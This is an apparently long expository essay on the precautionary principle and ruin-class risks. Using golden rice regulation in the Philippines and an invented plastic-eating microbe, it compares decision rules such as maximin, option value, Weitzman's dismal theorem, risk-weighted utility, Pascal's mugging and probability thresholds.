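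The harm from delaying the rice depends on how many of those deaths it would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of them occur in the Philippines, and that golden rice would prevent a tenth of these beyond what vitamin supplements and fortified food already prevent. It would then save 250 children a year. If each would otherwise lose 60 years of life, every year of delay would mean losing 15,000 life-years.

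The estimate could easily be much lower. If fortified food would have reached the same children, the rice would save nobody. Opponents in the Philippines also cited an Indian study that they said showed the rice has negligible beta-carotene, which breaks down quickly. This kind of uncertainty is normal in a cost-benefit analysis, and a trial could reduce it.

Taleb and colleagues reject the humanitarian case for modified crops. They call the argument from famine "a deceitful strategy" and compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They say hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and calculate that the United States turns more than 40% of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. They note that golden rice has alternatives, such as vitamin fortification, and argue that an error with the rice could do far more harm than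 the rice could do good.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" is right that the benefit of golden rice is only what it adds to the alternatives. But a better policy feeds nobody until a government adopts it, and cheaper corn doesn't cure a lack of vitamin A. The paper's comparison with Russian roulette also assumes what it needs to prove, because the danger in Russian roulette is known, while people disagree about whether golden rice carries any risk of ruin.

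If extinction took an average of 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people, the loss would be 320 billion life-years, even ignoring future generations. Under the invented figures above, a one-year ban loses 15,000 life-years, so it is justified if it removes a risk of extinction greater than about 1 in 21 million. Even a very small risk of ruin from the rice would therefore justify the ban, but if there is no such risk, the ban loses those life-years without reducing the risk of extinction. No one can measure a risk that small by counting past cases, so the decision has to rest on whether there is a credible way for the rice to cause ruin.

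Philippine courts have been hearing this argument for more than a decade. It began with Bt eggplant, which contains a protein from a soil bacterium that protects it against an insect pest. In the Court of Appeals' decision on golden rice, Justice Ong (2024) recounts that the court ordered a halt to field trials of the eggplant in 2013. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2015, partly because contamination might be irreversible. It reversed itself seven months later because the trials had already ended and there was nothing left to halt.

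Regulators approved golden rice for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked that permit and also halted work on the eggplant. The court cited "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties", TRT World reports, and said growing could not resume until the agencies submitted proof of safety and complied with the law. The government's rice institute, PhilRice, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. In December 2025 the ban was still in force and under Supreme Court review, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

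The court didn't find a risk of ruin, and much of its criticism concerned supervision. Regulators relied on scientific literature and complaints to watch for health effects, sellers didn't have to label the food, and it was unclear who would trace seed after one farmer resold it to another. The judges had an example in "Sige Sige" corn, which farmers had apparently produced for themselves from modified seed. This supports the claim that modified crops are hard to contain, but it doesn't show that they cause harm.

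Meanwhile, Philippine farmers were growing modified corn on 741,000 hectares in early 2025, and in April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc. If modified crops as a class threatened civilization, the corn should be stopped first. The court's reasoning is much closer to the Wingspread version of the principle than to the restricted one, because the court relied on unsettled science and a possible threat to health or the environment. Its reasoning is also open to an objection that the scientist Lantican raised after the 2015 ruling, in SEARCA's *SC verdict stunts research for food security says savant*, that no human activity can be guaranteed safe with full certainty.

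### Signs of a wrong classification

When someone places a hazard in the ruin class, the first thing to look for is a stated mechanism. For modified crops, Taleb and colleagues describe how genes and seed could spread, but say almost nothing about how the result could end civilization. Their worry about large quantities of nuclear power has the same gap. A missing mechanism doesn't prove that a hazard is ordinary, as chlorofluorocarbons show. The chance of an unknown mechanism is a reason to monitor and do research, and perhaps to expand slowly, but if it were also enough to justify a ban, the same argument could be used to ban any new technology.

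Another sign is that the features said to make the hazard ruinous also belong to practices that nobody proposes to ban. Conventional crops spread and are grown in monocultures, and vaccines reach billions of people. Sometimes we should worry more about the accepted practice. That may be true of uniform planting, but then the remedy should address the uniformity. Limiting the share of a staple crop that can depend on any one trait would reduce the risk from both modified and conventional varieties. It would also fit the approach of Taleb and colleagues, who would limit the quantity of nuclear power and who recommend barriers that keep shocks from spreading.

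Advocates of a ban should also be able to say what finding would change their verdict. Rupert Read's website states that only studies outside the laboratory could demonstrate that modified crops are safe, and that it is unclear how anyone could carry out such studies safely. If nobody can, no permissible study could ever justify lifting the ban. Some real risks of ruin may be like this, since nobody can test a nuclear war. But an advocate of precaution can usually say in advance what evidence would support relaxing a ban. For a modified crop, regulators might allow planting on one island where the crop has no wild relatives, measure how far its genes travel over ten years, and expand only if the distance stays below a published limit. Someone who would still refuse after a good result, and can't say what result would be good enough, isn't using the evidence to decide whether the crop poses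 a risk of ruin.

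## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unknown

A government that decides a hazard could bring ruin still has to choose whether to ban the activity, postpone it, allow a limited trial or let it go ahead, usually without a reliable probability of disaster. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and an invented case shows where their recommendations differ.

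Suppose a company wants to release an engineered microbe into the sea to break down plastic. The microbe reproduces, so nobody could remove it afterwards. If it is harmless, it will bring $20 billion in benefits over 20 years. But biologists have described a credible way for it to wipe out the plankton that most marine life depends on, and the collapse could spread far enough to end civilization. They can't say how likely this is. Suppose also that the collapse would cost $600 trillion. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports this figure as the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" for human extinction.

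### Break-even analysis

A government can sometimes decide without knowing the probability of harm. In break-even analysis, it calculates how likely or how large a harm would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, then checks whether the actual figure is clearly above or below that threshold. At a risk of 1 in 30,000, the microbe's expected loss is $20 billion, equal to its benefits. If the biologists disagree about the risk but all put it above 1 in 1,000, the government can refuse the microbe without waiting for them to agree.

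The method also works when the size of the benefit is unknown. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say which figure in that range is most likely, but even the lowest exceeds the cost, so the regulation is worth adopting. In another, a new technology has costs of $500 million and benefits of at least $600 million, so banning it would be a mistake.

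Break-even analysis fails when the range of probability estimates includes the break-even point. If some biologists put the microbe's risk at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 10 million, the calculation can't determine who is right. The old principle of insufficient reason is to treat all possible outcomes as equally likely. That would give the microbe a 50% chance of destroying civilization, or 33% if someone split the harmless outcome into "it works" and "it does nothing". Sunstein rejects this approach as arbitrary, since by assumption nobody has any reason to think the outcomes equally likely.

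### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. The worst outcome of releasing the microbe is the end of civilization, and the worst outcome of refusing is that the plastic stays in the sea, so under this rule the government refuses.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea" for most regulation. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that trials missed a serious long-term problem. Maximin rejects the drug. If the problem would injure 3 million people, the expected number of injuries is only 30.

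The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which maximin is reasonable. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006) he took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that nobody could accept.

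Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible. He illustrates the rule with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds should take the second, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. If she knew that chance was one in 10 million, the $100 option might be better, but the rule's first condition would fail because she would know the odds. His everyday example is buying insurance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

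The microbe seems to meet all the conditions, including the second, since the world could do without $20 billion spread over 20 years. But suppose the microbe would also end a disease that kills a million people a year. People would care a great deal about that gain, so the second condition would fail. Gardiner's rule would then no longer apply, so it would neither support nor oppose releasing the microbe.

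The second condition can also be read more broadly. Jonathan Aldred, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, the government should refuse even if accepting would end the disease. But Stefánsson found this refusal to trade off ruin against anything else too implausible to discuss seriously. The broader reading also makes the second condition nearly the same as the third. The narrower reading covers fewer cases but is much easier to defend.

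The requirement that threats be credible causes a different problem. Phillips-Robins argues that nobody can decide which threats are plausible enough without using probabilities, and that anyone who has probabilities might as well do a cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher David Resnik instead judges plausibility by whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence and resembles known cases. These criteria can exclude fantasies, but a threat can meet them and still be very unlikely, and they don't help us decide whether it is too unlikely to worry about.

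*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule matches people's intuitions about the main cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together match those intuitions better. That may be right, but a rule can give good advice in some cases without being the core of every form of precaution.

### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty. The least serious is that Gardiner's version is trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, whereas real precautions are expensive. The objection is fair, though a rule for easy cases can still be useful. For example, if the microbe's makers argue that nobody has shown the danger to be likely, we can use Gardiner's rule to explain why that isn't a good enough reason to let them go ahead.

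Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely risk-averse would use maximin, since anyone else would accept some risk for a large enough gain. Phillips-Robins agrees, and the heart drug is an example of such a risk. But the drug's risk is known to be 0.001%, and Gardiner's version of maximin applies only when the risk is unknown. For this reason Sunstein thinks the objection fails under full Knightian uncertainty, though he accepts that it may succeed when the probability is known to lie in a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%.

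Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins applies this to officials, who can decline a bet but must choose a policy. He also cites the Dutch book argument that people whose betting odds break the laws of probability will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the microbe is harmful, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it is harmless. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1 whatever happens.

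Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He gives the example of an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. An observer can learn something about the player from whether she plays, but can't learn the mix of balls in the urn that way.

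Both sides seem partly right. An official who uses expected value and refuses the microbe is acting as if the risk were above 1 in 30,000. Knowing this is useful because she can then ask whether she believes the risk is that high. But the figure is derived from her decision, so it isn't evidence for the decision.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that full Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%, and for a risk of ruin that range would be enough to justify very strong measures. The cases are harder when informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands, and Sunstein accepts that such cases exist. They are more likely with a new technology than with a familiar pollutant.

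### Where maximin gives the wrong answer

Even when probabilities are unknown, maximin can use up resources that people need for other things. Sunstein imagines a society threatened by up to 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and the same number of lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. A society following maximin would spend heavily on every catastrophe. It might spend everything on the first and have nothing left for the hazards that are 90% likely.

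Maximin also compares only how bad the worst outcomes are, not how likely each option makes them. Phillips-Robins points out that no policy can completely rule out a pandemic, so every policy has the same worst case and maximin can't rank them. The microbe case has the same problem if another country might release the microbe anyway. The worst outcome is then the end of civilization whether or not this government refuses, so maximin gives the government no reason to refuse, even if refusing would make the disaster much less likely.

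Other rules that use no probabilities can give different answers from maximin. In Hansson's case of the dying lake, the worst result of adding iron is −17, because the lake may die anyway and the iron would also harm animals. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favors doing nothing. Minimax regret compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. Adding iron could be worse than doing nothing by at most 5, while doing nothing could be worse than adding iron by 7, so minimax regret favors adding the iron. Hansson defends maximin's answer as the precautionary one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Both rules reject the microbe, since refusing it could leave the government at most $20 billion worse off than accepting it.

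### Sunstein's principle for catastrophic harm

Sunstein's own proposal keeps maximin's concern with worst cases but limits it. According to *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), special precautions make sense when catastrophe is possible, unless eliminating the worst case would cause far more serious problems than it solves. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons for this. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes there are no probabilities to use.

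The first two reasons correct mistakes in applying cost-benefit analysis, and only the third goes beyond it. Likewise, only some of the four conditions under which Sunstein later found maximin attractive go beyond cost-benefit analysis. In two of them, ordinary expected value already justifies eliminating the worst case, because it is either fairly likely or extremely bad. The other two are fat tails and Knightian uncertainty.

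To apply the principle, a regulator has to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. A regulator following maximin would choose the first. Sunstein says this is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for example if lives depend on it.

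If the bad outcome is equally likely under both options, the second is better on average unless that probability is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the −6 were −600, the first option would be better on average whenever the probability was above 0.83%. Maximin chooses the first option in both cases, but that choice is much easier to defend when the worst outcome is −600.

Sunstein also describes a technology that might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban. A ban would have the higher expected value only if the loss were more than 99.5% likely, so he thinks a regulator could reasonably allow the technology. When the downsides are similar and one option has a far better upside, he would even use the opposite rule, maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

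This creates a difficulty for anyone who stresses unlikely disasters, because a new technology may also offer what Sunstein calls "miracles", small or unknown chances of enormous benefit. He suggests that these may mirror worst cases. If the microbe carries a 1 in 40,000 chance of a $600 trillion loss, its expected loss is $15 billion. The same chance of it leading to a discovery worth $600 trillion would cancel that out.

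A possible miracle and a possible ruin are not fully symmetrical, because ruin is permanent, while a society that refuses the microbe can usually make the discovery later. The symmetry is closer if the benefit is needed soon, and closest if it would prevent some other ruin. So someone who cites a possible miracle against a precaution should also explain why it is needed soon.

The main weakness of the catastrophic-harm principle is that it doesn't specify how much cost is too much. It clearly rules out the microbe, because the possible loss is 30,000 times the gain. If the gain were $20 trillion, the loss would be only 30 times as large, and refusing would have the higher expected value only if the risk were above about 3%. Careful officials applying the principle could disagree about that case. Sunstein accepts this and says that in the hardest cases no simple rule is defensible and people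 have to use judgment.

### Paying to keep an option open

The government could wait and find out more rather than release the microbe now or ban it forever. Under Sunstein's principle for irreversible harm, regulators who lack information about such a harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He borrows the idea from finance, where an investor may pay today for the right to buy a share at $50 in six months. She loses a little if she never uses the right, but she can decide whether to buy after she has seen the price.

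Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied this to the environment in 1974. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) describes their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to loggers. Logging it can't be undone, but a preserved forest can still be logged next year. Fisher later listed three conditions for placing extra value on the reversible choice: the future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

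Suppose the microbe's $20 billion in benefits is split evenly between two decades. During the first decade, scientists could test the microbe in sealed tanks and find out for certain whether it is harmful. If the government waits for the results, it loses the first $10 billion but never releases a harmful microbe. The table gives the expected value of each choice in billions of dollars, ignoring the cost of the tests.

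| Probability that the microbe is harmful | Release now | Test, then release if harmless | Ban forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −40 | 10 | 0 |

At a risk of 1 in 40,000, an official who compared only an immediate release with a permanent ban would choose the release, which is worth $5 billion. Waiting is worth $10 billion. The $5 billion difference is the value of keeping the option open, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the tests.

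The table can also help people who don't know the probability, because waiting is better than a permanent ban in every row. They only need to judge whether the risk is above 1 in 60,000, and they may be able to agree on that even if they can't agree on a figure.

These results depend heavily on how likely the tests are to give an answer. Suppose the chance is only 30%. If the tests give no answer and the risk is still 1 in 40,000, the government won't release the microbe in the second decade either, because the expected loss of $15 billion is more than the remaining benefit of $10 billion. Waiting is then worth 30% of $10 billion, or $3 billion, which is less than the $5 billion from releasing the microbe at once. Waiting is better only if the chance of an answer is above one half. Anyone who proposes a pause should therefore be able to say what people will learn during it.

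Waiting may also do irreversible harm. If the plastic would permanently destroy $6 billion worth of coral during the first decade, waiting is worth only $4 billion even with perfect tests, and releasing the microbe is again better. Sunstein thinks this is the principle's main problem, because many disputes involve "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Climate policy is his example. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so Posner argued that cutting emissions early buys an option to slow warming later at a lower cost. But nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions, so some economists concluded that governments should wait.

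A choice that looks reversible may also become hard to reverse in practice. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, observed that officials are less willing to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one that has just begun. A limited release of the microbe might be safe in itself and still create an industry with a strong interest in continuing to use it. Similarly, a temporary pause may become permanent even after tests show that the microbe is harmless.

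Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the principle as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while new information arrives. This fits the microbe, since nothing terrible happens while the government waits, but it doesn't suit a hazard that is already growing, where keeping the option open may require acting at once.

### Expected utility and Weitzman's dismal theorem

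Many economists would calculate expected utility from the best available estimates, however rough, instead of using a special rule. When the probability distribution has a fat tail, the result may depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has seen.

Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem using estimates of how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a 90% chance of between 2 and 5 degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than 5. If the probability distribution is a bell curve, warming above 6 degrees is very unlikely, but if it has a fat tail, there may be a greater than 1% chance of more than 10 degrees. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that nobody knows which shape is correct.

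According to Weitzman's dismal theorem, the expected loss from such a risk is infinite under certain assumptions about uncertainty and preferences. Worse outcomes are less likely, but each further loss also hurts more, because people who have little left value what remains more highly. If the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, adding ever worse outcomes increases the expected loss without limit.

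As a simplified example, suppose utility is −1 divided by consumption, and today's consumption is 1. Utility is −2 if consumption halves once, −4 if it halves twice, −8 if it halves three times, and so on. Suppose also that the chance of exactly one halving is 1%, of two 0.5%, of three 0.25%, and so on. Each outcome then contributes −0.02 to expected utility (1% of −2, 0.5% of −4, and so on). Since there is no limit to the number of halvings, the sum is minus infinity. A society with this utility function would give up any share of its consumption short of 100% to remove the risk.

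William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of additional consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Changing either assumption in the example makes an enormous difference:

| Assumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk |
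|---|---|
| The original example | Any share short of 100% |
| No outcome is worse than having a millionth of today's consumption | 29% |
| No outcome is worse than having a thousandth of today's consumption | 17% |
| Each further halving is a quarter as likely, not half as likely | 2.6% |
| Utility is the logarithm of consumption | 2.7% |

Phillips-Robins also rejects the infinite loss, because nothing can be worse than extinction and people don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. But he admits that any limit on the loss is somewhat arbitrary and that the answer depends on it. In the table, moving the limit from a thousandth to a millionth raises the price worth paying from 17% to 29%, though few people have any intuition about the difference between those two levels of poverty.

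The theorem doesn't support any particular measure, though it is sometimes taken as an argument for extreme precaution. If every available policy leaves a fat tail of the same kind, every policy has an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. The theorem works better as a warning that an analyst who uses a bell curve because it is convenient may be leaving out most of the risk. Phillips-Robins draws a similar conclusion and recommends that agencies start with the numbers but also give a reasoned case in words.

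A decision rule can be more cautious than expected utility without being maximin. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even when they agree on every probability and utility. In her example, law school offers a 99% chance of a career worth 1, and music school offers a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure in either is worth 0. Law school has an expected utility of 0.99 and music school has 1, so music school is slightly better. But a cautious person might weight success by the square of its probability, which makes law school worth 0.98 and music school only 0.1.

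The same weighting roughly doubles the importance of a small chance of disaster. With it, releasing the microbe immediately stops being worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 60,000 rather than 1 in 30,000. Unlike maximin, it still permits a release if the benefit is large enough. Buchak argues that when a policy affects future people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, the government should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She therefore accepts very costly measures against a fairly small risk of climate disaster.

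Her approach needs probabilities, so it can't replace maximin when there are none. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) nevertheless holds that this kind of risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. The microbe example supports that view, because the government would still have an excellent reason to refuse even if it knew the risk was exactly 1 in 1,000.

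### What still divides Sunstein from Gardiner

Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, but he accepts much of what its more careful defenders want. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he called maximin appealing under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. More recently he has written that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait for more information. He counts pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence among these cases, and accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

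This doesn't contradict his paralysis objection, which was aimed at a rule that covers every speculative risk and ignores costs. His disagreement with Gardiner is mostly about the second condition. Gardiner thought climate change met it, because the cost of stabilizing emissions seemed manageable for the world economy and small compared with the possible damage. Sunstein replies that governments can't say they care little about the cost, because eliminating the worst case would mean much higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. He still agrees with Gardiner that governments should act, though not on how much cost they should accept. In 2008 he concluded that the irreversible losses from climate change justified larger cuts in emissions worldwide.

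Gardiner also thought there was a reasonable case that genetically modified crops met his conditions. Sunstein finds both that example and the philosopher Jon Elster's use of maximin for nuclear power badly out of date. The second condition is also a problem here, because it doesn't say whose gains count. People with plenty of food may care little about what golden rice could add to their diet, but the parents of a child going blind from a lack of vitamin A would care a great deal.

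## Checking whether tiny probabilities take over

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, so any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite gain. This defense of their rule doesn't rely on maximin or the value of keeping options open. If they are right, a government never has to estimate how likely a possible ruin is. But the rule then looks fanatical, meaning that it lets an arbitrarily small probability of an enormous gain or loss decide a choice. Anyone could use such a rule to stop any action by describing a way it might end the world.

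### The claim that ruin has an infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues measure a harm by how much it destroys and how long the destruction lasts. If a flood halves a town's output for four years, the town loses two years of output. Extinction has no end, so its harm adds up forever. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. They write that the possible gains, in contrast, are "necessarily finite". They apply this reasoning even to someone who expects the probability to be zero but isn't certain.

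A permanent loss isn't automatically infinite, though. Extinction takes away the future humanity would otherwise have had, which is probably limited. If a ruinous asteroid arrives once in 100 million years on average, and nobody ever learns to stop one, humanity can expect at most about 100 million more years. Taleb and colleagues' own argument about repeated risks also implies a limited future, because a civilization that faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin every year lasts about 10,000 years on average.

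Their measure would also make some gains infinite. A vaccine that eradicates a disease saves lives in every later year, so if permanent losses count as infinite, its benefit should too. If that vaccine also had a tiny chance of causing ruin, a regulator would have infinities on both sides and no way to compare them.

### Two ways the rule fails

Suppose a deadly engineered virus has escaped from a laboratory, and a government has two plans for containing it. The first leaves a 50% chance of human extinction and the second a one-in-a-billion chance. If extinction is an infinite loss, both plans have an infinite expected loss, and so does doing nothing. The rule therefore can't rank the responses to the danger it is meant to prevent. It can't rank any other options either, because nobody can show that any option has exactly zero chance of ending in ruin.

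Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* why options like these can't all be equal. Suppose a random number between one and a billion decides the outcome. The first plan leads to extinction if the number is 500 million or lower, and the second only if it is one. The second plan does at least as well as the first whatever the number is, and far better about half the time.

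The obvious fix is the lexical rule, which minimizes the probability of ruin and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. It correctly ranks the second plan higher, but it also requires any finite sacrifice for the smallest reduction in the risk. A measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves an expected 0.008 lives among the 8 billion people alive today. The rule would require that measure even if it caused a famine that killed 100 million people. Even if extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives (an invented figure), the measure would save only about 100 expected lives, far fewer than the famine would kill.

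Under this rule, ordinary goods would hardly ever count. Building a school probably changes the risk of extinction by some immeasurable amount, so two options would almost never tie on that risk and leave ordinary goods to decide between them. Beckstead and Thomas worry that people who care above all about infinite outcomes would be clueless about what to do, because only those outcomes would matter and nobody could tell how their choices affected them.

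Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a distant civilization that can either build an extremely good society or look for a way to achieve something infinitely good, which is almost certainly impossible. People obsessed with infinite gains would spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue even as they grew more certain that it would fail. A society that always minimized the risk of ruin would behave similarly, spending whatever it had to remove the last trillionth of a percent of risk.

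In practice the damage might be smaller, because the measures that best protect humanity's long-term survival may often also be good for ordinary reasons. Beckstead and Thomas accept this, but note that the reasons for acting would still be strange. Someone obsessed with infinite gains might avoid smoking mainly for the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite value, with lung cancer only a minor consideration.

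### Manson's comparison with Pascal's wager

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think his existence unlikely. If God exists, believers gain an eternity of happiness, and if he doesn't, they have lost only some time and a few pleasures. The philosopher Neil Manson compared this wager with what he called the catastrophe principle, as Turner and Hartzell report. Study notes on *Pascal's Wager* draw up a decision table for each, and the two have the same structure. For an infinite catastrophe, the table is:

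| | The activity would cause the catastrophe | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | Finite cost | Finite cost |
| Do nothing | Infinite loss | Finite result |

The best-known objection to the wager is that there may be many gods. A different god might offer an infinite reward only to unbelievers, or only to followers of another religion. Manson used the same objection against the catastrophe principle. In an example from notes on the *Precautionary Principle*, greenhouse gases might cause a catastrophe, but banning them might lead to war and a nuclear holocaust. These imagined catastrophes cancel out, so the table no longer supports either choice.

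If ruin is an infinite loss, this cancellation occurs even when nearly all the evidence is on one side. Suppose an activity has a 5% chance of causing extinction and the remedy has a one-in-10-million chance. Both have an infinite expected loss. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths instead, the activity has 400 million expected deaths and the remedy has 800, so they don't cancel. Manson's objection therefore works against any rule that treats ruin as an infinite loss or accepts bare possibility as evidence, but not against a rule that compares how likely the two catastrophes are.

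Taleb and colleagues have a partial answer. They warn that an intervention against a threat of ruin may create new systemic risks, so they prefer to remove the threat's cause. This works for a new technology, which people can refuse, but not for fossil fuels, because the world economy already depends on them.

Some defenders of precaution welcome the comparison with Pascal. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, uses arguments parallel to Pascal's to persuade people who doubt the models that predict a global catastrophe. Such arguments still need some evidence, from the models or elsewhere, that the precaution is less likely to end in catastrophe than the activity it restricts.

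### Pascal's mugging

Part of the problem remains even without the infinity. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment the philosopher Nick Bostrom published under that name in 2009, an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. The man thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

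A mugger can also use a threat. Suppose he asks a woman for $10 and says he will end the world tonight if she refuses. If she values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, the world is worth $80 quadrillion to her, and paying has the higher expected value if the chance that he is telling the truth is above 1 in 8 quadrillion. She probably has no idea whether the chance is that high. She could reply, as Manson might, that her $10 could be exactly what he needs to end the world.

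If the loss is finite, some probability is low enough for her to walk away, but if ruin is an infinite loss, she should hand over everything she owns at any probability above zero.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest defense is a probability threshold below which risks are ignored. Taleb and colleagues seem to use one without saying so. They treat some risks as "practically of probability zero" and write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is "not quite worrisome". Ignoring such small probabilities is sensible, but it contradicts the claim that ruin is an infinite loss, since an infinite loss multiplied by 10⁻³⁰ is still infinite.

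The philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating probabilities below some threshold as zero. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed ignoring very small probabilities in a letter of 1714. One of his reasons, as described in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020), is that always maximizing expected value works well on average over a great many choices, but people live only once, and their lives are too short for extreme long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that this is more convincing for decisions about one's own life than for moral decisions, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and among that many choices even long shots will sometimes succeed.

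According to a forum *Summary* of her working paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen accepts that a threshold protects people from Pascal's mugging but argues that it doesn't defeat the case for giving great weight to the far future. A threshold can exclude only arguments that depend on tiny probabilities, and an argument about ruin may not depend on them.

Anyone using a threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a new virus could end civilization in 100 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Someone who checks them separately will ignore all of them, although their combined probability is 1 in 20,000. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version called tail discounting, which considers the 100 scenarios together. For losses, it ranks the outcomes from worst to best and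 ignores only the worst ones whose combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties.

Tail discounting still gives bizarre results close to the threshold. Suppose one project has a 0.9-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and another has a 1.1-in-a-million chance of killing one person. With a threshold of one in a million, only the single death counts, so the rule ranks the project that might kill everyone as better. Beckstead and Thomas consider such results untenable. Moving the threshold only changes the probabilities at which such results occur.

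### How the ignored risks add up

The more serious problem with thresholds comes from the defense's own argument about repeated exposure. Suppose people carry out a million independent acts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin. The chance that at least one causes ruin is about 63%. But a regulator who assessed each act separately and ignored risks below 1 in 10,000 would ignore every one of them.

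A threshold for ignoring small risks would protect Taleb and colleagues from the charge of fanaticism, but they say that those risks accumulate.

A regulator could try to fix the threshold by applying it to whole policies instead of single acts. A policy that permits all million acts has a 63% risk, which the regulator can't ignore. The regulator can still ignore the mugger, because even if there were a billion such muggers, each with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of telling the truth, the combined risk from refusing them all would be only 1 in 100 billion.

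But the result depends on how the regulator groups the acts:

| Grouping of the million acts | Risk from each group | With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 single acts | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ignored |
| 20,000 programs of 50 acts | 1 in 20,000 | Ignored |
| 1,000 programs of 1,000 acts | About 1 in 1,000 | Counted |
| One policy for all of them | 63% | Counted |

The acts and the total risk are the same in every row. A company that wants approval would ask the regulator to look at its program alone, while an opponent would ask her to look at the whole industry. Stefánsson found a similar conflict between parts and wholes in rules that cap risk. The regulator could avoid choosing a boundary by grouping together everything humanity will ever do. But the total risk would then almost certainly exceed any reasonable threshold, so every tiny risk would count again and the threshold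 would have no purpose.

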